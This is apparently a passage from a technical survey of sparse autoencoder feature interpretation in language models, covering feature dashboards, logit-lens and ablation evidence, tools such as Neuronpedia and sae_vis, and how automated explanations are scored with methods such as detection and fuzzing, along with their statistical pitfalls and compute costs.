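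Most of the other logit weights are probably noise. The group trained a second model from a different random starting point, and it also has an Arabic feature. The activations of the two Arabic features have a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. The PLOS feature and its counterpart in the second model have an activation correlation of 0.98, yet their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both PLOS features strongly promote the full stop that follows the journal's abbreviation, and their effects on all other tokens are small and unrelated. The group attributes the noise to interference between features that share neurons.

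Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models through feature dashboards, has a page for feature 20,230 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Two language models have labelled this feature, one as "links to additional information for further reading" and the other as 'instances of the phrase "Read more."' The ten most promoted tokens include ">>", "»", "›" and a right-pointing arrow, which websites often put after a "Read more" link, but also "Juliet". The most suppressed tokens, among them "utilizing", "sucker" and "endeavor", have no evident theme. Some entries look garbled because the page prints a token's raw bytes as letters, so the arrow appears as "âĨĴ".

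Even a large logit weight may have little effect if the feature's activations are too small, or if the feature fires only where other features have already made the promoted tokens extremely unlikely. The approximation of the normalization step may also be poor. Bricken and colleagues ruled out these problems for the Arabic feature by checking its effects directly.

For a feature in a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, dashboards multiply the feature's direction by the final matrix and skip the layers in between. Researchers call this further approximation the logit lens. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, studied the resulting weights for features in layer 8. The weights for a typical feature formed a bell-shaped histogram with a few outliers, and the positive outliers often belonged to related words.

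Some of the exceptions can't be recognised from ten tokens. The purpose of feature 4,467 was not obvious from its dashboard, but when Bloom and Lin divided the histogram into tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't, the two groups separated clearly. The feature promotes tokens without the leading space, which in GPT-2's vocabulary are mostly punctuation and continuations of words. The full histogram for feature 89 showed that it promotes all-capitals tokens of many lengths, although it had appeared to promote only those made of a space and two capital letters.

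A test borrowed from biology can find such patterns automatically by checking whether a given set of tokens ranks unusually high among a feature's logit weights. Someone has to propose the sets in advance, and a match can be misleading. Feature 2,896 matched a list of boys' names, but "boys' names" would have been a poor label. The feature also promoted titles such as "Mr", and the tokens it suppressed most were associated with women. Judging by its activations, it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his".

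The logit lens is harder to interpret in GPT-2 because the model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Feature 18,206 promotes girls' names, but it also fires on them, most strongly on the second token of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as "ole" in "Carole". It may represent the name the model has just read and play no role in predicting another. In any model, the logit lens also misses a feature's effects through later layers, which could be most of its total effect.

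### Ablation effects

A more direct check is to remove the feature and see what happens to the predictions. Researchers call this ablation. Bricken and colleagues ran the model on a passage as far as the neurons and replaced each activation vector **x** with

$$\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

They then ran the rest of the model and compared the probability of each actual token with its original value. The dashboard underlines a token in blue if the feature helped predict it and in red if the feature made it less likely. The underline normally comes after the activation that caused it. For example, if the feature fires on B in the sequence A, B, C and helps predict C, B has an orange background and C has a blue underline.

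In one short passage, removing the Arabic feature made every token in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. The effects were similar but smaller at about half that activation. Across the examples, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The group also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed activation, and the model's continuation matched the label.

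Ablation can show that a feature's apparent mistake helps the model predict text. The DNA feature fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", a standard way to write the start of a DNA sequence. The group's program for recognising DNA classified this as a false alarm, since an apostrophe and a hyphen are not DNA. But removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the DNA letters that follow.

The underlines show only effects on the tokens in the passage. If the feature strongly promoted a token that did not come next, we see at most a small loss for the token that did. Removing a single feature may also have little effect if similar features are active too. In a model with several layers, the cause of an underline can be hard to locate, because ablation removes the feature from the whole passage at once and later layers can carry its influence from one token to another.

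Some features may have no theme. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object to the assumption behind the usual methods that every feature has a meaning one can infer from its activations. They argue that features also inherit computational roles from the SAE's training objective. They look for these roles in the weights, without example texts, and then test them with ablations. If they are right, when a feature's examples have nothing in common, it may be more useful to ask what computational role the feature plays than what it means.

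### Correlated neurons and similar features

A dashboard usually lists the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with the feature's, to check whether the SAE has merely found a neuron that was already easy to interpret. For the Arabic feature, the most correlated neuron over about 40 million examples was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic made up only a small part of its activity. The researchers also looked for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples and found only one, which had a single such example.

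The neuron listed as "most correlated" with a feature may be only weakly correlated with it, since some neuron always ranks first. Neuron 489 is also the top match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. The top match for the base64 feature had a correlation of 0.18.

We could instead look at the neurons with the largest weights in the feature's direction. For the Arabic feature, 27 neurons have weights with an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest weights are negative. The direction is a broad mixture, so looking at any single neuron would not have revealed the feature. Bricken and colleagues found correlation more reliable for finding similar neurons, because in rare cases it identified a similar neuron that the weights did not. They suggest that this may be because neurons work on different scales.

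Lists of similar features are also useful because larger dictionaries often divide a concept among several features. Base64, for example, had one feature in a dictionary of 512 features and three in the main dictionary. If a feature doesn't fire where its label suggests it should, one of its neighbours may fire there instead. Neuronpedia ranks neighbours by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This score doesn't show how neighbours differ in what they fire on. Two of the base64 features promote nearly the same tokens, but one fires on letters and the other on digits, so a reader has to compare their examples to tell them apart.

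### How interpretable did the features look?

Bricken and colleagues also used this kind of evidence to compare features with neurons. A rater scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater first formed an interpretation from the promoted tokens and the examples at all activation levels, then gave points for each of the following.

| What the rater judged | Points |
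|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any promoted tokens that did not fit had clearly different effect sizes from those that did | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because the one-point item applies only when some promoted tokens don't fit. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Intervals with weaker activations were less consistent with the feature's overall interpretation, possibly because the SAE had found a direction at a slight angle to the correct one, which would cause stray weak activations.

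The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to dismiss, but the only rater, Adam Jermyn, was an author of the paper and had helped write the rubric. Jermyn did not know which units were features, but a second rater might have used the scale differently, as annotators did in the BERT study. The study also excluded the dead and nearly dead features, about 11 percent of the dictionary.

The rubric may also overrate weak activations. Only the judgement about the activating tokens is specific to an interval, while the others concern the feature as a whole. A feature with full marks on the other judgements would get 9 points for an interval in which none of the tokens fitted the label, and the group described features scoring above 8 as "quite interpretable". The finding about weaker intervals is therefore better evidence than the total scores of how far down the activation range a label holds.

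### sae_vis, SAEDashboard and Neuronpedia

Anthropic's pages covered its own small models. In March 2024, *SAE-VIS* (McDougall, 2024) announced sae_vis, an open-source library for making similar dashboards. The library can show one feature with its examples or rank the features that respond to a given prompt. A comment under *SAE-VIS* reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was already using the library and no longer had to write its own. *SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) lists later versions, which added a table of correlations between features and let a reader hover over a token to see how ablation changes the probability of the correct token.

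McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), adapted from its code, produces dashboards in large numbers and can export them to Neuronpedia. It also supports cross-layer transcoders, a variant of SAEs that works across the layers of a model.

Most people without their own SAE can see a dashboard on Neuronpedia, a site created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin. By late 2026, visitors could search more than 50 million features and other directions, in models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4 31B. They can search the explanations, or enter text to see which features it activates. On the page for a whole SAE, they can also sort the results by density or highest activation and set a density threshold, which helps remove features that fire on almost everything.

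The top left of a feature's page shows the explanation and the name of the language model that wrote it. The logit weights, density and top activations are below. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, explains that visitors can vote on an explanation, add their own and leave comments. They can also type in any text to see where the feature fires.

This last option is useful when parts of a page suggest different interpretations. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini has labelled feature 26,625 in layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". But the tokens the feature promotes most are "typical" and "example", followed by others such as "sample" and the Chinese and Turkish words for "example", none of which relates to interfaces. Perhaps the feature fires when an example is about to follow, and the snippets GPT-4o mini was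 given happened to come from software manuals. Or the feature may respond to interfaces, and the promoted tokens reflect how manuals are written.

If the examples all come from manuals, they can't show whether the feature responds to descriptions of an interface, as labeled, or to text that is about to give an example. The feature fires on 0.041 percent of tokens, which would be about 1,300 tokens in the dashboard's sample, and the explainer is given only the strongest activations. Someone could test the label by typing in a cooking lesson that is about to give an example, and then a description of an interface that isn't. If the feature fired on the first and not the second, the label would be wrong.

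Such tests can add a lot to what the examples show. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a similar tool for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku linked the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers substituted one year after another into the same prompt, the head responded strongly only up to 1986. Neither the examples nor the analysis of which features caused the link had revealed this limit.

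Luger and colleagues could tell little about another head from its examples except that it linked places and people. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many of the original examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit this pattern. Custom text can show that a unit does something without showing that this is most of what it does.

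### Dashboards for other kinds of units

An SAE feature's activation is never negative, so one list of top examples covers its strongest activity. Units that can also have negative activations may need two lists. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a dashboard for a small OpenAI model that writes Python code and has mostly zero weights. The model's neurons can have one meaning when positive and another when negative, so the dashboard shows the top positive and top negative activations side by side, with a separate explanation for each. For example, one neuron is most positive on the keyword `for` and most negative on the built-in function `sorted`.

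Ordinary Python files contain comments and variable names with words the model had never seen in training, and the top examples from these files made no sense. Lin and colleagues removed or replaced the unfamiliar words, and the examples became easier to interpret. They also had to write new instructions for the explainer, which had been producing labels such as "snippets of code". They warn that the release still needs validation before anyone uses it for research.

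By November 2026, Neuronpedia also listed sets of ordinary neurons for GPT-2 Small, so readers can examine that model's neurons and SAE features on one site. Another tool shows two features side by side, such as one from Gemma 3 4B and one from its instruction-tuned version.

Logit weights are of little use for a model that sorts texts into categories, because it doesn't predict a next token. *SAEfarer*, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), replaces them with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's answers with the correct ones. Each feature's page compares the model's answers on texts that activate the feature with its answers on the whole dataset. For a model that classifies news articles, this revealed a feature associated with science and technology stories that the model misclassifies as business. This is a correlation, so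 a reader would still need to remove the feature to find out whether it causes the errors.

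## Explaining and scoring SAE features with language models, 2023 to 2025

The blind ratings of Anthropic's first dictionary covered only 162 features and neurons. To test more, Bricken and colleagues adapted a procedure that OpenAI had used on neurons, giving similar evidence to Claude 2, then Anthropic's strongest language model. Claude wrote an explanation for each feature and then, in a separate conversation, predicted the feature's activations from that explanation. Later pipelines also used an explainer and a scorer, but changed which snippets they read and what the scorer had to judge, and these choices determine which mistakes the scores can reveal.

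### Predicting activations with Claude 2

For each feature, Claude read 49 snippets to write the explanation and 60 new ones to test it.

| Type of snippet | For explaining | For scoring |
|---|---|---|
| From the highest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| From 12 lower intervals, two each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |

The snippets in the last row are the hardest. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, these snippets contain "the" in text about other subjects. An explanation that mentions only the word would lead the scorer to predict activations where there are none. OpenAI's standard test had no such snippets.

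The explainer also received the interval each snippet came from, the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and eight worked examples written by people. The scorer received its 60 snippets in random order, without the true activations, and predicted a whole number from 0 to 9 for each of the nine tokens in every snippet. The score was the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the true activations, which compares their ranks instead of their sizes. The ordinary correlation gave almost the same results.

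Claude predicted feature activations significantly better than neuron activations, in agreement with the human ratings. The test was also harder for the scorer than OpenAI's, because half of the snippets came from across the feature's range of activations. OpenAI used a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, which for a sparse feature mainly tests whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero.

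Claude sometimes failed to mark off its explanation, and the scorer then also received all the reasoning before it, which could include specific words that activate the unit. But this happened more often for neurons (19 percent) than for features (13 percent), and the long explanations scored similarly to the short ones. A more serious caution is that features from a model with randomly shuffled weights had an even higher median score.

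### Weighting the snippets by how common they are

Most of the group's features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so activating text is far more common in the test than in ordinary text. To correct for this, the group also tried importance scoring. Tokens from random snippets get a weight of 1, and tokens from an activation interval get

$$\text{weight} = \text{feature density} \times P(\text{interval} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

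Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and its activations are either on or off. The ten random snippets contain 90 tokens, with a total weight of 90, and the feature probably fires on none of them. Each of the 30 snippets from the activation intervals contains at least one firing token, and 30 such tokens have a total weight of only about 0.0002. If we ignore the remaining tokens, whose weights are also tiny, three explanations would score as follows.

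| Explanation | Firing tokens predicted, by weight | False alarms on random tokens | Weighted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All | 0 | 1.00 |
| Much too narrow | A quarter | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct except for one false alarm | All | 1 | 0.014 |

An explanation that leads the scorer to predict almost no activation can therefore score well, while a single false positive ruins the score of a much more complete one. Bricken and colleagues concluded that importance scoring favours overly restrictive explanations, which describe where a feature doesn't fire instead of where it does. Many features' scores dropped to nearly zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

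The penalty for false alarms is defensible, because a scorer that wrongly predicts an activation on one random token in 90 will be wrong about 110 times for every time it is right. But 90 tokens are far too few to measure such a rate, so one unlucky token can determine the score. Removing the weights makes the score less noisy but too lenient towards broad explanations.

### Grading text against a rubric

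In 2024, Templeton and colleagues repeated the prediction test on 100 random features of Claude 3 Sonnet and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus writing and scoring the explanations. The features again scored higher on average. The group also found that newer models could judge more accurately whether a text matches an explanation, so it had Claude 3 Opus grade the match directly.

| Grade | Relation of the explanation to the text |
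|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted tokens |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted tokens or the context near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

The group applied this rubric to about 1,000 activations of each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude rated texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the explanations and gave lower grades to texts with weaker activations. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature sometimes fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

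This could happen for several reasons. The strength of an activation may reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the explanation may be slightly wrong. The explanation should mention places like the bridge if the feature represents them too, but not if the weak activations are noise, and the grades alone aren't enough to determine which is true.

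The group chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, though randomly chosen features also got better grades than neurons from the preceding layer. A more basic limitation is that Claude graded only text on which the feature fires, so the rubric measures specificity. An explanation such as "famous bridges" could get high grades for the Golden Gate feature even though the feature does not fire on most famous bridges.

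To check sensitivity, the group took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages and removed any English in parentheses. The Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to the English name, but the test covers only one feature and a handful of sentences that are obviously about the bridge. The group didn't measure sensitivity for most features.

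Hand-written tests were better at showing how broad an explanation should be. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It could have represented typos in general, typos in code, or errors in Python. The feature also fired when the group put the same misspelling in C and Scheme code, but not when they put it in an English sentence. It fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function as well. The group concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but perhaps not all of them, because they suspect that other features represent other kinds.

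The wording of explanations can also affect research results. To find out which concepts the dictionaries covered, Templeton and colleagues ran the model on phrases naming a concept, took the five most active features on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet explain them. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman did not count as a match for Feynman, but one that said "especially" instead just barely did. A different explainer could therefore change the count even if the dictionary stayed the same.

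### Testing features without an explanation

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described two tests in which Claude predicts activations directly from a feature's example texts. The researchers had often seen features fire on one prompt but not on another that seemed to fit equally well. For example, a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

In the contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or the taste of coffee. The researchers look for features that are active on only one of the sentences. Claude then reads a feature's examples and predicts which sentence activated it. In the sort test, Claude reads the strongest examples of two features and another snippet, and predicts which feature the snippet activates. Random guessing scores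 50 percent on both tests.

These tests use no written explanation, so a wrong answer can't be caused by a badly worded one. Either the feature does not follow a recognisable concept, or its examples don't make the concept clear, or Claude failed to see it. The tests are therefore better suited to comparing SAEs than to checking labels. Anthropic used them to compare several newer types of SAE with its original design. The newer types did better, but the tests could not reliably distinguish them from one another. Anthropic had selected its measures by checking that they improved as the SAE's training loss fell, which assumes that a lower loss means better features.

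### EleutherAI's pipeline

In July 2024, EleutherAI published a pipeline that kept the written explanation but simplified scoring. Its scorer answers a yes-or-no question about each snippet instead of predicting a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues presented a more developed version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The code is an open-source library called delphi, which *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes as the current standard for labelling SAE features.

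Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating text. They consider knowing when a feature fires more important than knowing how strongly, because a sparse feature is almost always at zero. Predicting its average non-zero activation whenever it fires, and zero otherwise, could therefore account for most of the variation.

Ignoring activation strength can make a measure of explanation quality less reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on units whose correct explanation they already knew, testing how consistently each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while F1, which uses only on/off values, reached 0.81. Most of these units were neurons in a model's final layer, so correlation's advantage may not carry over to SAE features.

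The pipeline records every feature's activations on 10 million tokens of web text, then selects 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens each for every feature. The explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives each snippet as text with markers around the firing tokens, followed by a list of those tokens and their activations. It is instructed to describe briefly what the examples have in common. A scorer then receives the explanation and a new set of snippets, some activating and some not.

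A feature that depends on text a hundred tokens earlier will probably get a poor explanation, because the explainer isn't shown that text. Paulo and colleagues chose short snippets to keep the cost down, and relied on the scores to filter out poor explanations.

The resulting explanations vary a lot in quality. In a random sample of the features strongly active in one ordinary sentence, the explanation "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue" scored 0.90 on detection and 0.82 on fuzzing. Another explanation, about verbs "indicating necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity", scored 0.63 and 0.59. It is so vague that almost any paragraph would contain something that fits it.

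### Detection and fuzzing

For the detection score, the scorer receives five whole snippets at a time and predicts which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes a demonstration with an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position".

| Snippet | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Names Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | Active |
| Discusses the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | Silent |
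| Reports on a defensive end at a media day | Silent |
| Discusses which videos can carry ads | Silent |
| Names the tackle and guard in a team's line | Active |

A defensive end is also a football position, so a scorer could reasonably mark the third snippet as active. It would then get four of the five right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

In detection, the scorer doesn't have to find the token the feature fires on. If a feature fires only on the word "end" in snippets about football, an explanation about football in general could still get a high detection score. Fuzzing tests this finer distinction by putting markers around some tokens in each snippet and having the scorer decide whether every marked token fits the explanation. The demonstration for fuzzing uses the same explanation.

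| Marked tokens (in bold) | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Patriots **tight end** Rob Gronkowski | Correctly marked |
| know this **about** offensive line coaches … demanding **men** | Wrongly marked |
| LSU **defensive** end Isaiah Washington speaks **to the** | Wrongly marked |
| **running backs** … Defensive **end** Carroll Phillips | Correctly marked |
| **line** … **tackle** Byron Bell at **tackle** and **guard** | Correctly marked |

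The third snippet is wrong because "to the" has nothing to do with football positions. In the fourth, the end of "Defensive end" counts as correct, even though the detection demonstration treats a defensive end as not activating the feature. The explanation is loose enough to allow both answers.

A fuzzing score also depends on how researchers make the wrongly marked snippets. In the first version of its fuzzing test, EleutherAI took seven activating snippets from each tenth of the activation range, marked five correctly, and marked random non-activating tokens in the other two. EleutherAI reported that the scorer "utterly fails" on the wrongly marked snippets, and suspected that the task was too hard.

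Other papers have changed the mix of snippets used in fuzzing. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used half correctly marked snippets, a quarter activating snippets with the wrong tokens marked, and a quarter non-activating snippets with random marks. Its detection test took activating snippets only from the stronger half of the activation range, which makes them easier to recognise. Van der Ben and colleagues restricted fuzzing to activating snippets and reported an AUROC instead of balanced accuracy. The marks can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule that ignores the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on stored fuzzing tests, compared with 0.838 for language-model scorers.

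### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues' other two scores based on example texts don't ask a model for a verdict. The surprisal score uses the fact that a relevant explanation should make a text easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of each snippet twice, once after reading the explanation and once after reading the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". The information value of the explanation for that snippet is

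$$\log p(\text{snippet} \mid \text{explanation}) - \log p(\text{snippet} \mid \text{stock phrase})$$

Suppose the explanation is "text related to banking". If a sentence about deposit insurance is 20 times as probable with this explanation as with the stock phrase, its value is ln 20, or about 3. A sentence about tides that is equally probable with either has a value of 0. The surprisal score is the AUROC of these values.

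The embedding score treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the explanation and each snippet into vectors, and the score is the AUROC of the cosine similarities between the explanation and the snippets. This is the fastest of the four methods, so researchers can test many more snippets. Replacing the 400-million-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve the scores. Paulo and colleagues also introduced a fifth score, for explanations of a feature's effect on the model's output.

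### Agreement with people and with simulation

People rated how well 81 explanations matched individual texts, using a four-point scale similar to the rubric for Claude 3 Opus. They rated 700 texts, with at least five for each feature. The table shows each score's Spearman correlation with these ratings and, for a separate set of 800 explanations, with simulation.

| Score | What it is based on | Human ratings | Simulation |
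|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Marked tokens | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | Predicted activation of every token | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | Whole snippets | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | Probability of the snippet | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | Similarity to the snippet | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With only 81 explanations, the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these scores and the bottom two is much harder to explain that way. The human scale may also have favoured fuzzing and simulation, because its highest grade was for an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", which is close to what those two methods test.

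The scores fall into two overlapping groups. Fuzzing and simulation depend on finding the right tokens, while detection, surprisal and embedding depend on recognising the right kind of text. Detection correlates at 0.71 with embedding and 0.62 with surprisal, both higher than its correlation with simulation. It also correlates fairly well with fuzzing, at 0.73.

The exceptions are useful for diagnosis. One feature of Gemma 2 9B mostly fires on "is". Its explanation, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but the explanation was too vague about which sentences activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell a marked address from other marked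 text, but had much more difficulty predicting which parts of the address the feature fires on. An average of the scores would hide both problems, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

### Which examples the explainer should see

Paulo and colleagues tested their design choices on just over 500 features. They scored each explanation on 100 snippets that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. The table gives the median scores for explanations generated from different kinds of examples.

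| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating snippets | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Snippets from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (explanation of a random feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow. One feature fires on words such as "buffer". Given its top examples, the explainer described a buffer as something that separates or protects, and the explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer also included "buff" and the name "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature appears to respond at least partly to the letters, not just to the idea of a buffer.

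A wider sample can also hide the pattern. Another feature's top examples were about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range, its explanation described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description fits much of English, and it scored 0.57 and 0.54, close to chance.

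Explanations written from examples across the whole activation range score higher on average, but the test favours them because its activating snippets are also drawn from the whole range. EleutherAI had noted in 2024 that matching the explainer's examples to the test should raise the scores. Explanations written from only the top-activating examples were better at rejecting text that does not activate the feature, and they lost accuracy mainly on weaker activations. Someone who plans to use only strong activations might reasonably prefer them, while someone who treats every non-zero activation as meaningful needs the broader explanation, or two explanations for different parts of the range.

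Most other choices had little effect. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 examples gave no further gain. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help. Explanations by the larger Llama model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person all had median fuzzing scores of 0.75 or 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The person's explanations scored highest on simulation, at 0.36 compared with 0.29 for the larger Llama, although this comparison covered only 100 features.

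All these gains are small compared with the differences between features. With the standard settings, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. Small gains in the median are also weak evidence that one SAE is better than another, since van der Ben and colleagues found that pipeline choices affect scores more than the SAE's architecture does.

### What a high score means for a rare feature

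A test with equal numbers of activating and silent snippets says little about how an explanation will perform on ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, activating examples make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant contexts for each feature. Suppose a feature fires in one of every 10,000 contexts. With a certain explanation, a scorer recognises 90 percent of the contexts in which the feature fires, but also wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others. Its balanced accuracy is

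$$\frac{0.90 + 0.95}{2} = 0.925$$

This would be an excellent detection score. In a million ordinary contexts, however, the predictions would look like this.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts active | 90 | 49,995 |
| Scorer predicts silent | 10 | 949,905 |

Of the 50,085 contexts that the scorer marks as active, only 90 activate the feature, so about 0.2 percent of its positive predictions are correct. In a test with 100 activating and 100 silent snippets, 90 of the same scorer's 95 positive predictions would be correct, or about 95 percent.

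Half of the scorer's positive predictions would be right only if it wrongly accepted no more than about one silent context in 11,000. A test with 100 silent snippets can't measure such a low rate. A scorer that wrongly accepted one silent context in 1,000 would have a 90 percent chance of making no errors on the test's silent snippets, but only 8 percent of its positive predictions on ordinary text would be right. Researchers would need about 30,000 silent snippets without an error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000.

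The scorer may also cause some of the errors. Even with a perfect explanation, a language model that wrongly marks 1 in 100 inactive snippets as active will produce about 100 false positives for every real activation of this feature. The 0.2 percent figure therefore describes the explanation and the scorer together. It matters most to someone who wants to find a feature's activations from its explanation. Balanced accuracy can still be informative for comparing explanations, provided that the test includes the kinds of text on which they differ.

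Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in several common measures. They took a correct explanation and doubled the number of inputs it covers by adding random ones. For a feature that fires in one context out of 10,000, half of the positive predictions would then be wrong, but balanced accuracy would fall only from 1 to 0.99995. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 percent of the vision and language units they tested. AUROC and correlation on a mixture of top and random examples also failed this test. F1 and ordinary correlation passed, at least on data with realistic proportions of inputs that do and don't activate the unit.

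Changing the formula without changing the data isn't enough. F1 would be 0.92 in the balanced test above but below 0.004 on ordinary text. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) therefore also reports F1 scores adjusted for how often each feature fires. This adjustment still requires an accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate, and Gao and colleagues had already warned that precision is extremely expensive to measure when GPT-4 has to simulate the activations.

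Random snippets that don't activate the feature also make the test too easy, because they rarely contain the near misses that would cause false alarms. Bricken and colleagues had included top-activating tokens in other contexts for this reason, but Paulo and colleagues' standard test used random non-activating text. Delphi's documentation now describes an option that searches for non-activating snippets similar in meaning to the activating ones. These are more likely to expose an explanation that is too broad, but they aren't a representative sample, so their error rate can't be used as the error rate on ordinary text.

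EleutherAI also tested explanations by generating text from them, as Huang and colleagues had done for neurons. A language model wrote ten texts for each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the texts activated the feature. Some of these explanations may have left out necessary context, or the language model may have written poor examples. The method can also make an overly broad explanation look correct. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" but its explanation is "the word 'stop'", a model might write only sentences with "don't stop", all of which would activate the feature.

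## What dashboards and explanations cost for millions of features

Labelling a dictionary has four costs: running the model and its SAE over a large body of text, storing the examples that will appear on the dashboards, generating explanations with a language model, and scoring those explanations. One run over the text serves every feature, but each feature needs its own explanation and score, and scoring is the largest cost in most published budgets.

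### Running the model and the SAE

To find out which features fire on a token, the encoder multiplies the activation vector by one row of weights per feature. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the number of operations per token is

$$2 \times \text{width} \times \text{number of features}$$

where the width is the length of the vector. For a width of 4,096 and a million features, this is about 8.2 billion operations. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion per token, so the encoder adds roughly half as much again. Over 10 million tokens, the model and the encoder together need about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 40 minutes on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

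The decoder takes very little compute, because it only adds up the directions of the few active features. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips inactive features wherever possible, which in theory makes training up to six times as efficient. The encoder can't skip any, since it has to compute a feature's value to know whether the feature is active. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder still took much of the compute and its values took much of the memory. For a million features at two bytes each, a batch of 8,192 tokens produces 16 gigabytes of values, nearly all of which then become zero.

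### Collecting the examples in one pass

What remains for each token is a short list of nonzero activations. A program can go through this list, update the record of each feature on it, and then discard the list. For each activation, it does the following:

1. Add one to the feature's firing count.
2. Add one to the histogram interval that contains the activation.
3. Compare the activation with the smallest one in the feature's list of the *k* strongest so far. If the new one is larger, it replaces the smallest. (The first *k* activations go straight into the list.)
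4. Update a random sample of *m* activations. The first *m* go straight in. After that, the *n*th activation enters with probability *m*/*n* and replaces a randomly chosen member of the sample.

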